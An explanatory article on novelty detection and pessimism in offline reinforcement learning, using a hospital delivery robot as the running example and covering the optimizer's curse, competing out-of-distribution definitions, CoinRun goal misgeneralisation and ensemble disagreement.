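# Novelty Detection and Pessimism Under Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning Agents

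## Background: how agents learn from data and where the data run out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions from numerical rewards. The agent observes its situation, acts, receives a reward and ends up in a new situation. Over many rounds, it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Agents can fail badly in situations that their training did not cover. One defence is novelty detection, in which a detector flags unfamiliar situations so that the agent or a person can react. Another is pessimism, which applies earlier, when the agent chooses what to do. A pessimistic agent values each option at the low end of the range consistent with the data, which steers it away from options it has little data about.

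### A robot and its logs

A hospital robot, for example, carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. Three corridors leave the pharmacy. For a year, a hand-written controller has driven the robot, always through the east or south corridor, and logged every trip. The logs contain nothing about the north corridor, which might be a shortcut or might end in stairs.

Such a task is usually described formally as a Markov decision process, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* as a tuple $(S, A, T, d_0, r, \gamma)$. A state $s$ in $S$ contains everything relevant about the situation, which here means the robot's position, its battery level and whether it has medicine on board. An action $a$ in $A$ is a move. The dynamics $T(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$, and $d_0$ gives the probability of each starting state. The reward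 $r$ is 1 for a delivery and 0 for any other step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot reached the present state. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it needs 17. Suppose the east corridor takes 17 steps and the north corridor, if clear, takes 15. By going north, the robot could gain 0.02, but it would lose the whole 0.84 if it met the stairs.

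These numbers are Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted future reward of taking it in a given state and following a given policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\middle|\; \text{take } a \text{ in } s,\ \text{then follow } \pi\,\right].$$

A learner estimates Q-values from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Q-learning, the classic method, moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. Updating an estimate from the estimates for the next state is called bootstrapping. The alternative is to learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and to plan with its predictions.

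One more definition does a lot of work later. The visitation distribution of a policy records how often the policy reaches each state and action. In the discounted form that Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use, it is

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

This distribution puts zero weight on the north corridor for the old controller, but it may put most of its weight there for a new policy trained on the old controller's logs.

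### Learning with and without the chance to try

An online learner keeps acting while it learns. If a robot overestimates the value of the north corridor, it goes north, finds the stairs, and lowers its estimate after one bad trip. Offline reinforcement learning does not allow this correction. The learner receives a fixed dataset, collected by some behaviour policy, and must produce a policy without further contact with the environment. People accept this restriction because trial and error on patients, or with heavy machines, is dangerous or expensive. The set of states and actions that the data cover is called the support of the dataset.

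A better policy must act differently from the one that produced the logs. Levine and colleagues therefore describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions about courses of action that nobody took. How well the logs can be used to answer them depends on coverage, and a simple measure of coverage is the largest ratio $d^\pi(s,a)/d^D(s,a)$ between the new policy's visitation distribution and the distribution of the data. For a policy that enters the north corridor, the ratio is infinite because the denominator is zero. Steier (2025) explains in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that an online agent can create coverage by collecting new data, while an offline agent is limited to the coverage in its logs, and that where the ratio is infinite, no method can reliably improve on the old policy without further assumptions. One such assumption is that value is a linear function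 of a few known features, such as length and floor type. Jiang and Xie show that, under this assumption, the data need only cover the relevant feature directions, so trips through other corridors can be used to determine the value of an unvisited one. The guarantee may not hold if value is not linear in those features.

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested how much the missing correction matters in practice. They trained two agents with the same architecture on the same batches of data in the same order, but only one, the active agent, chose the actions that generated the data. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that were sufficient for the active agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 percent of states on average.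 In about 12 of the games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, by a margin that grew with training.

In a follow-up, Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive network the active network's bootstrap targets. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still did badly in all but the easiest games. They conclude that the root of the problem is that a flexible network extrapolates wrongly to actions that are rare in the data, and that bootstrapping amplifies this. Overestimation is therefore a large part of what goes wrong offline, but removing it is not enough to make an agent competent.

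### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose porters leave a fire door in the east corridor shut on about half of all mornings, with no pattern. With another year of logs, the robot could estimate this fraction more precisely, but it still couldn't predict whether the door will be shut tomorrow. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment. The robot's uncertainty about the stairs in the north corridor is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data and collecting data would reduce it.

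The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less sharp than the definitions suggest. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, notes that measuring more features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a copy of the porters' rota might make the door predictable. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the two-way split is too coarse for machine learning.

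More data reduce an agent's uncertainty only if they come from the right place, and an offline learner cannot choose that place. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a problem with two regions. All the training data come from the first region and consist of fair coin flips. The label in the second region equals a hidden bit, about which the flips carry no information. However many flips the dataset contains, the uncertainty about the second region stays at exactly one bit, but a single observation there removes it. In the robot's case, the hidden bit is whether the north corridor has stairs. Ten more years of trips through the east corridor would not reveal this, but one look north would. If a small fraction $\eta$ of trips does go north, the number of trips the robot needs grows roughly as $1/\eta$. The construction is extreme, because the logged corridors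 in a real building carry some information about the others.

### Detection in the simple case

The simplest setting for novelty detection is an image classifier, such as a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs from the training data in some respect that one can name: a new animal, a new camera, photographs taken at night. A detector computes a score for each picture, such as the probability that the network assigns to its most likely label. An engineer then uses ordinary pictures held back from training to set a threshold, perhaps so that 5 percent of them would set off a false alarm. The detector raises an alarm for any picture on the wrong side of the threshold. The network's answer does not affect which photograph comes next. If the pictures are also independent draws from one distribution, the engineer can measure performance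 in advance with very little theory. Jiang and Xie give the standard bound for a classifier, which says that with $n$ test pictures, the measured error rate lies within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$ of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10,000 pictures and 95 percent confidence, that is about 1.4 percentage points, and the same bound holds for the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold. Performance is harder to measure for the robot, because what its camera records next depends on which way the robot has just turned.

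### Why the highest estimate is too high

An offline learner that chooses the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick unfamiliar options, for a purely statistical reason.

A learner at a junction faces ten corridors, each with a true value of 0. Its estimates of those values are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so each is unbiased, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces that paper's figures, in which the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.03 with four. The excess keeps growing as options are added, but more and more slowly.

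The proof takes one line and needs neither normality nor independence. Let $i$ be the option with the highest estimate $\hat v_i$ and $j$ the option with the highest true value $v_j$. Then

$$\hat v_i - v_i \;\ge\; \hat v_j - v_j,$$

because $\hat v_i \ge \hat v_j$ and $v_i \le v_j$. The right-hand side averages zero if the estimates are unbiased, so the left-hand side, which is the disappointment, averages zero or more. The size of the effect does depend on the details. It shrinks when the true values lie far apart, and it shrinks when the errors are positively correlated, as they may well be if one network produces all ten estimates. The 1.54 is therefore an illustration and not a forecast for any particular system.

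Q-learning takes a maximum in the target of every update, so an overestimate at one state raises the estimates for the states before it. If the junction's value is 1.54 too high, then a state ten steps before it on a fixed route inherits an error of $0.99^{10} \times 1.54$, or about 1.39. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that estimation errors can cause overestimation whatever their source. If the estimates for $m$ equally good actions have errors that sum to zero and a mean squared error of $C$, the maximum is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, which is a third for ten actions and $C = 1$. They also found overestimation in DQN, which learns Q-values with a deep network. On six Atari games, its estimates consistently ended up well above the rewards it went on to collect, and in the two most extreme games its scores dropped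 when the overestimation began.

Their remedy, Double DQN, uses one set of weights to pick the action and another to evaluate it. This reduces overestimation, though *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) still describes it as a partial fix. It also does not solve the offline problem, since the paired agents in Ostrovski and colleagues' Atari experiment already used it.

Underestimates do much less harm than overestimates. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives a bound on regret, the gap in value between the best option and the chosen one. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first is small if at least one good option is not badly underestimated, and the second is the largest overestimate of any option. A learner can therefore underestimate nearly every option and still choose well, but a single large overestimate can lead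 it to choose badly. For the same reason, even a large amount of excellent data may not be enough. Logs of a near-perfect controller allow an accurate estimate of that controller's value, but the learner can still overestimate any of thousands of other policies.

### Subtracting a penalty or adding a bonus

Pessimism deals with the second term directly. In its simplest form the agent ranks options by

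$$\hat v_i - \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times option $i$ appears in the data and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is a lower confidence bound. In the junction example as it stands, the penalty would change nothing. All ten estimates are equally uncertain, so subtracting 2 from each leaves the same corridor on top, and the only gain is a more sober figure for its value. Pessimism changes a choice only where uncertainty differs between the options.

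Suppose instead that the corridors have different amounts of data. One has a true value of 0.5 and 100 logged trips, so its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1. The other nine each have a true value of 0 and one logged trip, and the highest of their estimates averages 1.48. An agent that picks the highest estimate will choose one of these nine about 96 percent of the time. With $\beta = 2$, the corridor with 100 trips scores about $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$, while the best of the other nine scores about $1.48 - 2 = -0.52$, and the agent chooses one of the nine only about one time in ten. The average true value of its choice rises from 0.02 to 0.45. The north corridor has no logged trips, so its penalty is infinite and the robot stays out of it.

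Jiang and Xie state the general guarantee. If the lower bounds lie below the true values, the agent's shortfall against the best option is at most the gap between that option's true value and its lower bound. Uncertainty about the other options does not affect this limit. The same reasoning applies to any other option, so the agent does nearly as well as any good option that the data cover thoroughly. Valid lower bounds are hard to obtain, however. Counting visits works for ten corridors but fails for camera images that never repeat exactly. Practical methods therefore need a substitute for counts. MOPO, for example, subtracts a penalty from the rewards in a learned dynamics model, and CQL pushes down the Q-values of actions that the data do not support.

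If the north corridor in the same example really is a short cut, a pessimistic robot never finds out. Online learners therefore often add the uncertainty term instead of subtracting it, ranking options by $\hat v_i + \beta/\sqrt{n_i}$, an upper confidence bound. With the numbers above, the best-looking of the nine poorly known corridors scores about 3.48 against 0.7 for the well-logged one, so the robot tries it. If the corridor is worthless, its estimate falls towards 0, and after 100 trips its bonus has shrunk to 0.2, which leaves it well below 0.7. The robot wastes some trips before it stops choosing that corridor. This deliberate optimism differs from the accidental overestimation in Q-learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that a bonus goes to options that the agent treats as uncertain, whereas overestimates from the maximum appear where it treats its values as certain.

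Whether optimism or pessimism works better depends on how long the agent will keep learning. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, study a learner that starts with logged data and then acts for some number of rounds. If the logs cover every option but one and only one round remains, the optimistic rule picks the unknown option, however good the known ones are. Over many rounds, the pessimistic rule does worse because it may never try a good option that the logs cover poorly. Their algorithm starts out pessimistic and becomes more optimistic as it plays more rounds.

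Even in purely offline problems, the case for pessimism depends on the standard of comparison. Sentenac and colleagues note that the optimistic rule does as well offline as the pessimistic one in the worst case over all possible problems, up to logarithmic factors, because the best option may be one that rarely appears in the logs. Pessimism does better when the comparison is with the policy that produced the logs, or when that policy was already close to the best. This applies to a hospital replacing a controller that works.

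## What counts as novel for an agent

An agent's logs contain states, actions, next states and rewards, and any of these can be new while the rest stay the same. A program that sorts photographs, by contrast, can encounter only one kind of novelty, an unfamiliar photograph. Researchers define novelty for agents using different parts of the logs, so two detectors can classify the same event differently even though both work as designed.

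### Five things that can be new

The simplest case is a new state. Suppose the hospital robot takes a lift to the basement, which appears nowhere in its logs. The visitation distribution of the logged data, $d^D$, is then zero for every basement state $s$, or $d^D(s) = 0$. Camera images hardly ever repeat, so checking for exact matches would mark almost every state as new. Engineers instead measure how far a state is from the logged ones.

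An action can be new in a well-known state. At the junction outside the pharmacy, for example, $d^D(s) > 0$, but $d^D(s,a) = 0$ for turning north. Offline learners face this constantly. It cannot happen to an agent running the same fixed deterministic policy that generated its logs, because that agent always takes the same action in a given state.

A transition is new when the state and action are familiar but the outcome has changed. For example, after the cleaners wax the east corridor, the robot brakes at its usual spot and slides a metre too far, because the transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ are no longer those that generated the logged data.

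Sometimes every step looks normal and only the sequence is strange. The robot finds the fire door shut on about half of all mornings, so one shut door means nothing. Twelve in a row would happen by chance once in 4,096 runs of twelve, and a porter would suspect that someone had locked it. If the robot's readings capture the whole state, the probability of a sequence is just a product over its steps,

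$$p(s_0,a_0,s_1,\dots) = d_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t).$$

With a fixed policy, a strange sequence of normal steps therefore suggests either that the dynamics have changed in a way that no single outcome reveals, as with the door, or that the readings leave something out. A smudge on the camera lens is an example of the second, because it pushes every reading slightly in the same direction. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) built test environments around this idea in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*. They added noise to an agent's readings and, partway through a run, made each noise value depend on an earlier one, for example by $Y_t = \phi Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, while keeping the size of the noise the same. In the simplest of these environments, a detector that scored one transition at a time did no better than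 chance.

Finally, the link between reward and visible features can break. During the year of logging, the ward's reception desk stood under a green sign, so driving to the sign was equivalent to delivering the medicine. If the hospital then moves the desk, the floors and motors behave as before and the reward for a delivery is still 1, but driving to the green sign no longer earns it.

### Competing definitions

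Müller, Illium and colleagues argued in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that most detectors for agents solved an ordinary pattern-recognition problem and used the agent only as a source of data. One group had flipped the agent's images upside down at test time, and another had replaced some observations with ones from a different environment. A general-purpose vision model with no information about the agent could probably have detected either change. Müller and colleagues wanted researchers to study changes in the agent's world itself, such as weakened brakes on a car.

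In this definition, a context $c$ fixes the states and dynamics that the agent meets, and it may drift while the agent is running. Some contexts are normal and all others are anomalous, and a good detector gives every normal context a higher score than every anomalous one. This covers both the basement and the waxed floor. But the definition takes as given which contexts are normal, which is the hard decision. The detector also has to infer $c$, because nobody observes it directly.

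Nasvytis and colleagues divide anomalies into two kinds. A sensory anomaly changes the agent's observations without changing the dynamics of the environment, while a semantic anomaly changes the transition function. They adapted both terms from work on classifiers, where fog over a photograph of a cat is a sensory change and a photograph of a horse is a semantic one. Agents have no labels, so the transition function is used instead. In 2023, Haider and colleagues had proposed reserving "out-of-distribution" for severe changes to the decision process itself, but Nasvytis and colleagues object that this left no good name for a faulty sensor. Both kinds of anomaly can occur together, as in their example of a self-driving car in a hailstorm, where ice obscures the camera and makes the road slippery.

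The distinction is useful to whoever has to repair the robot, but it is incomplete as a definition of novelty. The robot has never been in the basement, yet neither term clearly applies there, because its sensors work and the floor obeys the usual physics.

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, try to close this gap by defining everything through transitions. A transition is out-of-distribution if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training. This can happen because the agent reaches a state that it met too rarely in training (state-based, like the basement) or because the transition function itself has changed (environment-based, like the wax). Let $T_t$ be the transition function that the agent experienced in training, $T_d$ the one in deployment, $\Pi$ the policy and $\delta$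 a tolerance. The obvious condition compares the two directly:

$$\Pr\big(T_t(s_2 \mid s_1,\Pi(s_1)) \neq T_d(s_2 \mid s_1,\Pi(s_1))\big) > \delta.$$

Prashant and colleagues reject this as too narrow, because a state whose outcomes were wildly random in training and still are would pass as normal. They compare the actual next state with the expected one instead:

$$\Pr\big(\mathbb{E}_{T_t(s \mid s_1,\Pi(s_1))}[s] \neq s_2\big) > \delta, \qquad s_2 \sim T_d(\cdot \mid s_1,\Pi(s_1)).$$

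Taken literally, this condition also catches ordinary randomness. If the fire door is open, the robot moves on by two metres, and if it is shut, the robot stays where it is. The expected position is one metre along, where the robot never ends up, so the condition holds every morning. For discrete states, Prashant and colleagues suggest replacing the average with the most frequent outcome, but the door would still produce the other outcome about half the time. This is partly deliberate, because they want to include highly random states. It is still odd to call the outcome novel, because the door's randomness is aleatoric and the robot has met the shut door some 180 times. Their working detector is less sensitive to this randomness than the formula. It measures how badly a neural network reconstructs the next state and compares that error with errors from normal operation, which would include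 mornings with the door shut.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) gives the broadest definition, under which a deployment is out-of-distribution if any component of the loop between agent and environment differs from the training set-up. This definition covers every possible change, but its weakness is that it counts every real deployment as out-of-distribution, since none matches its training in every component.

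### Novelty, model error, danger and incompetence

Novelty and danger often coincide, but either can occur without the other, even though people tend to treat an unfamiliar situation as a sign that something is about to go wrong.

A Christmas tree in the lobby, well clear of the robot's path, is novel, but the dynamics model still predicts every movement correctly, nobody is at risk, and the medicine arrives on time.

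Model error can also occur without novelty or harm. Suppose the robot tows a small trolley that sways on every turn, and the dynamics model is too small a network to capture the swaying. Its predictions are wrong at every corner, although the logs contain thousands of corners and the swaying harms nobody. Mittag and colleagues therefore call a large prediction error ambiguous. It may mean that the transition is abnormal, or only that the normal dynamics have several possible outcomes, that the model has too little capacity, or that the action's effects are hard to learn. They are also concerned about the opposite case, in which an agent encounters new states and actions but each single transition remains perfectly predictable. This would happen in a basement with the same floor tiles as the ward.

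A situation can be dangerous without being novel. Suppose a robot has crossed a hospital corridor every day for a year while porters rush emergency beds to theatre. Its model gives the right probability of a collision, and it crosses as carefully as any robot could, but that probability is not zero. Conversely, Müller and colleagues warn against assuming that every anomaly is dangerous. Incompetence doesn't imply novelty either, since a robot may miss its charging dock on a third of its attempts, exactly as it did throughout training.

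Novelty can even help an agent. When Nasvytis and colleagues added noise to the underlying state of Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum the agent must swing upwards, its reward tended to rise. They left this test out of their benchmark because they defined noise strength by how much it reduced reward.

Uncertainty about value is distinct from the likelihood of a transition, and Prashant and colleagues consider what happens when the two disagree. On the familiar approach to the pharmacy junction, the robot's value estimate may be uncertain because of what might follow, even though the present transition is ordinary. Prashant and colleagues count this as in-distribution for now, with possible trouble later. The waxed corridor is the reverse case. The value estimates there are confident because the logs are plentiful, but the robot could not have learned about the wax from those logs.

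### Three hard cases

Suppose the robot's position sensor starts to lag by five steps. Each reading is a place where the robot was five steps earlier, so no single state looks unusual. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test suite with nine kinds of injected fault, includes this fault. From a set moment on, it replaces each recorded state with one from up to ten steps earlier and leaves the recorded actions unchanged. With a lag of $k$ steps, the log pairs the action $a_t$ with a movement from $s_{t-k}$ to $s_{t-k+1}$, which the earlier action $a_{t-k}$ caused. In a straight corridor, both actions are "forward", so the transitions look normal except for one apparent jump backwards when the lag begins. At a corner, the log pairs a command to turn with a movement straight ahead.

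Under a definition based on transitions, the lag is novel mainly when the robot changes what it is doing. Under the definition of Nasvytis and colleagues, it is a sensory anomaly the whole time, although there may be no evidence of it for long stretches. The benchmark adds the lag by editing its recordings afterwards, so its policy never acts on stale readings. A real robot would start its turn late and might well hit the wall, which would also produce new states.

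When a motor does not always follow commands, whether the fault counts as a novel transition depends on whether the engineer treats the motor as part of the agent or part of the environment. Mittag and colleagues test such a fault in a simulated lunar lander, which sometimes repeats an earlier engine action regardless of what the policy commands. The log's action column holds only the commands, and relative to those the transitions have changed. They have not changed relative to the actions the engines carried out, because the lander's physics are the same. Treating the motor as part of the environment makes the fault a semantic anomaly. The detector that did best on this fault in the benchmark used only a measure of how unusual the states were. Mittag and colleagues caution that it detected the fault's consequences, as the lander drifted into unfamiliar positions, and did not diagnose the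 motor.

Then the hospital paints the corridor walls yellow. If the state consists of position, battery level and cargo, no state is new and no transition has changed, but if it is the camera image, every state in the corridor is new. The paint fits the definition of a sensory anomaly, and it makes a component of the loop differ from training. None of the formal definitions accounts for the fact that wall colour is irrelevant to a delivery robot. Müller and colleagues think that such knowledge has to come from domain experts. Makers of self-driving cars already write specifications of the conditions, such as types of weather and traffic, in which the car must operate safely.

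A detector should not ignore something just because it has no effect on the task. Müller and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that passes the first signs of a forest fire beside the motorway. The fire doesn't affect the drive from one town to the next, but the operator would certainly want to hear about it. In the hospital, thin smoke might change the camera image less than the yellow paint does.

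### The coin that moved

A well-known experiment on the fifth kind of novelty, a broken link between reward and visible features, uses CoinRun, a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a single coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin. The game generates new levels automatically, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them.

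In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end. Then they put the coin at a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the enemies and jumped the gaps, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

An agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident, so the raw score is misleading. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested an agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them, while a policy that only moved right and jumped at random collected it in 55.50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava may explain the difference. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand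 wall and kept jumping against it, although the coin was in plain view behind the agent.

Langosco and colleagues also examined what the agent had learned. Its actor chose the moves, and its critic estimated the value of each situation. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, but the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases. In place of the coin, the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, and the actor had learned to move right.

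The name for this failure is goal misgeneralisation. Armstrong and colleagues define it with a true reward $R$, a substitute reward $R'$, training environments $\mathcal{E}$ and test environments $\mathcal{E}'$. Writing $\pi^R$ for a policy that maximises $R$, the agent's policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\pi \approx \pi^{R'} \approx \pi^{R} \ \text{ on } \mathcal{E}, \qquad \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \not\approx \pi^{R} \ \text{ on } \mathcal{E}'.$$

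It differs from incompetence. In slides on the experiment, Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from the failure of an agent whose images they corrupted by changing the contrast, which they class as a failure of capability.

Whether the moved coin is novel depends on the definition. It is novel as a state, since no training image showed a coin in the middle of a level. But every test level is a new image, and a detector that measures distance between images may give a moved coin a lower novelty score than an unusual arrangement of platforms. The transition function has not changed, so the level is not an environment-based case for Prashant and colleagues, though it could be a state-based one. A learned dynamics model might make the same mistake as the critic and predict that the level ends at the wall. It would then register an error when the level continues, but only after the agent has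 run past the coin. The physics is unchanged, so the level is not a semantic anomaly. The agent's observations are also uncorrupted, so the level is a sensory anomaly only if any change in what the agent sees counts as one. For Müller and colleagues it is an unfamiliar context, provided that the coin's position was defined as part of the context. The definition of Mittag and colleagues includes both the moved coin and the yellow paint.

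Watching the agent's behaviour does not help much either. *OIL-AD* (2024), a framework for finding anomalous sequences of decisions, attributes them to a changed intention (an unusual reward) or an unexpected transition. The CoinRun agent still runs right, as it did in training, so its behaviour gives little sign that anything is new.

A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) makes it hard to defend any definition of novelty based on states alone. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere. A coin near the left-hand side is outside the training data of both this agent and the original one, but only the original agent ignores it. Distance from the training data therefore cannot by itself distinguish the agent that fails from the one that succeeds. Langosco and colleagues also greatly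 reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels.

### What a detector needs before "unfamiliar" means anything

An engineer who wants an alarm for unfamiliar situations first has to choose which variables to monitor, since yellow paint is new in pixel data but doesn't appear in a list of positions. If the variables include actions, the engineer must also decide whether to record the commands or what the motors did. The engineer then has to choose the unit of comparison. An alarm that checks single states will miss the lagging sensor, one that checks single transitions will miss the smudge and the locked door, and one that checks ten-step windows will miss changes that take a month to develop.

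The detector also needs a reference dataset, and the choice of dataset affects what counts as novel. A robot's daily trips through the north corridor are always novel relative to the old controller's logs, but normal relative to the robot's own last month of trips. As Müller and colleagues note, the data usually cover only some of the contexts that people would call normal, so the first snowfall may set off an unwanted alarm. Someone therefore has to list the changes to ignore and decide how many false alarms the staff will tolerate.

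Even all of this is not enough to detect the moved coin, because the detector also needs some information about the task. Rewards are often unavailable once an agent is deployed, so the detector cannot rely on a drop in score. The training levels fit two goals equally well, reaching the coin and reaching the end, but now that the coin has moved, these goals require different moves. A detector that kept both goals as candidates could compare the moves each one requires and raise an alarm while the coin was still ahead.

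## Ensemble disagreement as a measure of what an agent does not know

Engineers train several models, called an ensemble, on the same logs and measure how far apart their predictions are for a given state and action. This spread, called ensemble disagreement, is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. A pessimistic agent can use it in place of a visit count, because the agent can compute it even for a camera image that has never occurred before.

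### Training the members

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) sets out the basic recipe, in which all members have the same architecture and training data. Only the random seeds differ, so each network starts from different weights and trains on the data in a different order. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) describes a version for dynamics models that also varies the data. Each member trains on a bootstrap sample of $n$ random draws, with replacement, from the $n$ logged transitions. A given transition is missing from a sample with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 37 percent, so each member trains on roughly 63 percent of the distinct transitions, some of them more than once.

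Each member learns to output a mean $\mu_m(s,a)$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2(s,a)$ for the next state. For a single number, such as the robot's position along a corridor, training minimises the average of

$$\frac{(s'-\mu_m)^2}{2\sigma_m^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma_m^2$$

over the member's sample. A larger variance shrinks the first term and increases the second. The best compromise is a variance equal to the average squared error that remains around the best mean, and this is how a network can learn that the outcome at the fire door is a matter of chance.

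To see why the members agree in some places and not in others, suppose the robot has braked only from 0.5 and 1 metre per second, and stopped after 0.1 and 0.4 metres. One member fits these logs exactly with the curve $0.4v^2$, and another fits them exactly with the line $0.6v - 0.2$. At 0.75 metres per second they predict 22.5 and 25 centimetres, but at 2 metres per second they predict 1.6 metres and 1 metre. Training corrects any member that is wrong about a logged case, and networks are usually smooth enough that this also constrains their predictions for the cases in between. The logs don't determine the prediction at 2 metres per second, so it depends on arbitrary factors such as the initial weights. However, training doesn't make the members disagree there. If every member had learned the straight line, they would all predict 1 metre and all be wrong, because stopping distance grows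 with the square of speed.

### Splitting the variance

Treat the ensemble as one predictor that picks a member at random and draws the next state from that member's distribution. The variance of this predictor is exactly

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

where $M$ is the number of members and $\bar\mu$ is the average of their means. The first term is the noise that the members predict on average, and the second is their disagreement.

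Three models predict how far the robot will move in the next step. At the fire door, it moves two metres if the door is open and none if it is shut. The door is open half the time, so the true mean is 1 metre and the true variance is 1 square metre. The logs contain no data from the north corridor.

| | Fire door: mean (m) | Fire door: variance (m²) | North corridor: mean (m) | North corridor: variance (m²) |
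| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Model B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Model C | 1.02 | 1.01 | 2 | 0.06 |

At the door, the aleatoric variance is 1.00 and the epistemic variance is 0.0003. In the unknown north corridor, they are 0.05 and 0.67. The total is larger at the door (1.00) than in the corridor (0.72), so an agent that avoided high total variance would avoid the door when it should avoid the corridor. Some methods therefore use only the spread of the ensemble members' means, as *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) does.

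*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) tests the split between epistemic uncertainty and noise on a toy problem with a known correct answer. Fifty simple learners estimated the distribution of a noisy quantity, and each used any given update with probability one half. The variance of their means shrank in a similar way to the exact Bayesian uncertainty, but more slowly, and their estimate of the noise was slightly too low.

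Neural networks separate the two kinds of uncertainty less cleanly. The 0.05 for the north corridor is an extrapolation, because the models have no logged trips from which to learn how noisy that corridor is. If every network is too small to capture the trolley's swaying, they will all fit it as noise, and the error will be counted as aleatoric even though the motion is perfectly regular. Benechehab and colleagues classify this kind of mismatch between model and world as epistemic, but disagreement between the networks does not measure it.

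### Disagreement and prediction error

After training, disagreement depends only on the state and the action, so the robot can compute it at the junction, before turning north. It can compute prediction error, the distance between the predicted next state and the real one, only after it has moved.

However, disagreement cannot reveal a change in dynamics in a familiar state. When the robot brakes on the freshly waxed floor, its position, speed and command are the same as on hundreds of logged trips, so the ensemble members make the same predictions and agree as closely as before. The prediction error jumps as soon as the robot slides a metre too far, whereas disagreement may rise after the slide if the robot ends up somewhere unfamiliar.

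Prediction error can be high even when nothing is new, as Mittag and colleagues pointed out. The best-known illustration is the noisy television, a thought experiment in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). Researchers often reward an exploring agent for prediction errors, so that it seeks out what it has not yet learned. If its world contains a television showing static, the error there never falls, and the agent may stay in front of the screen forever. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent can switch on with a remote control, producing unpredictable outcomes at will. If the hospital robot's monitor relied on prediction error, it would raise a false alarm every time the robot passed a television in the waiting room.

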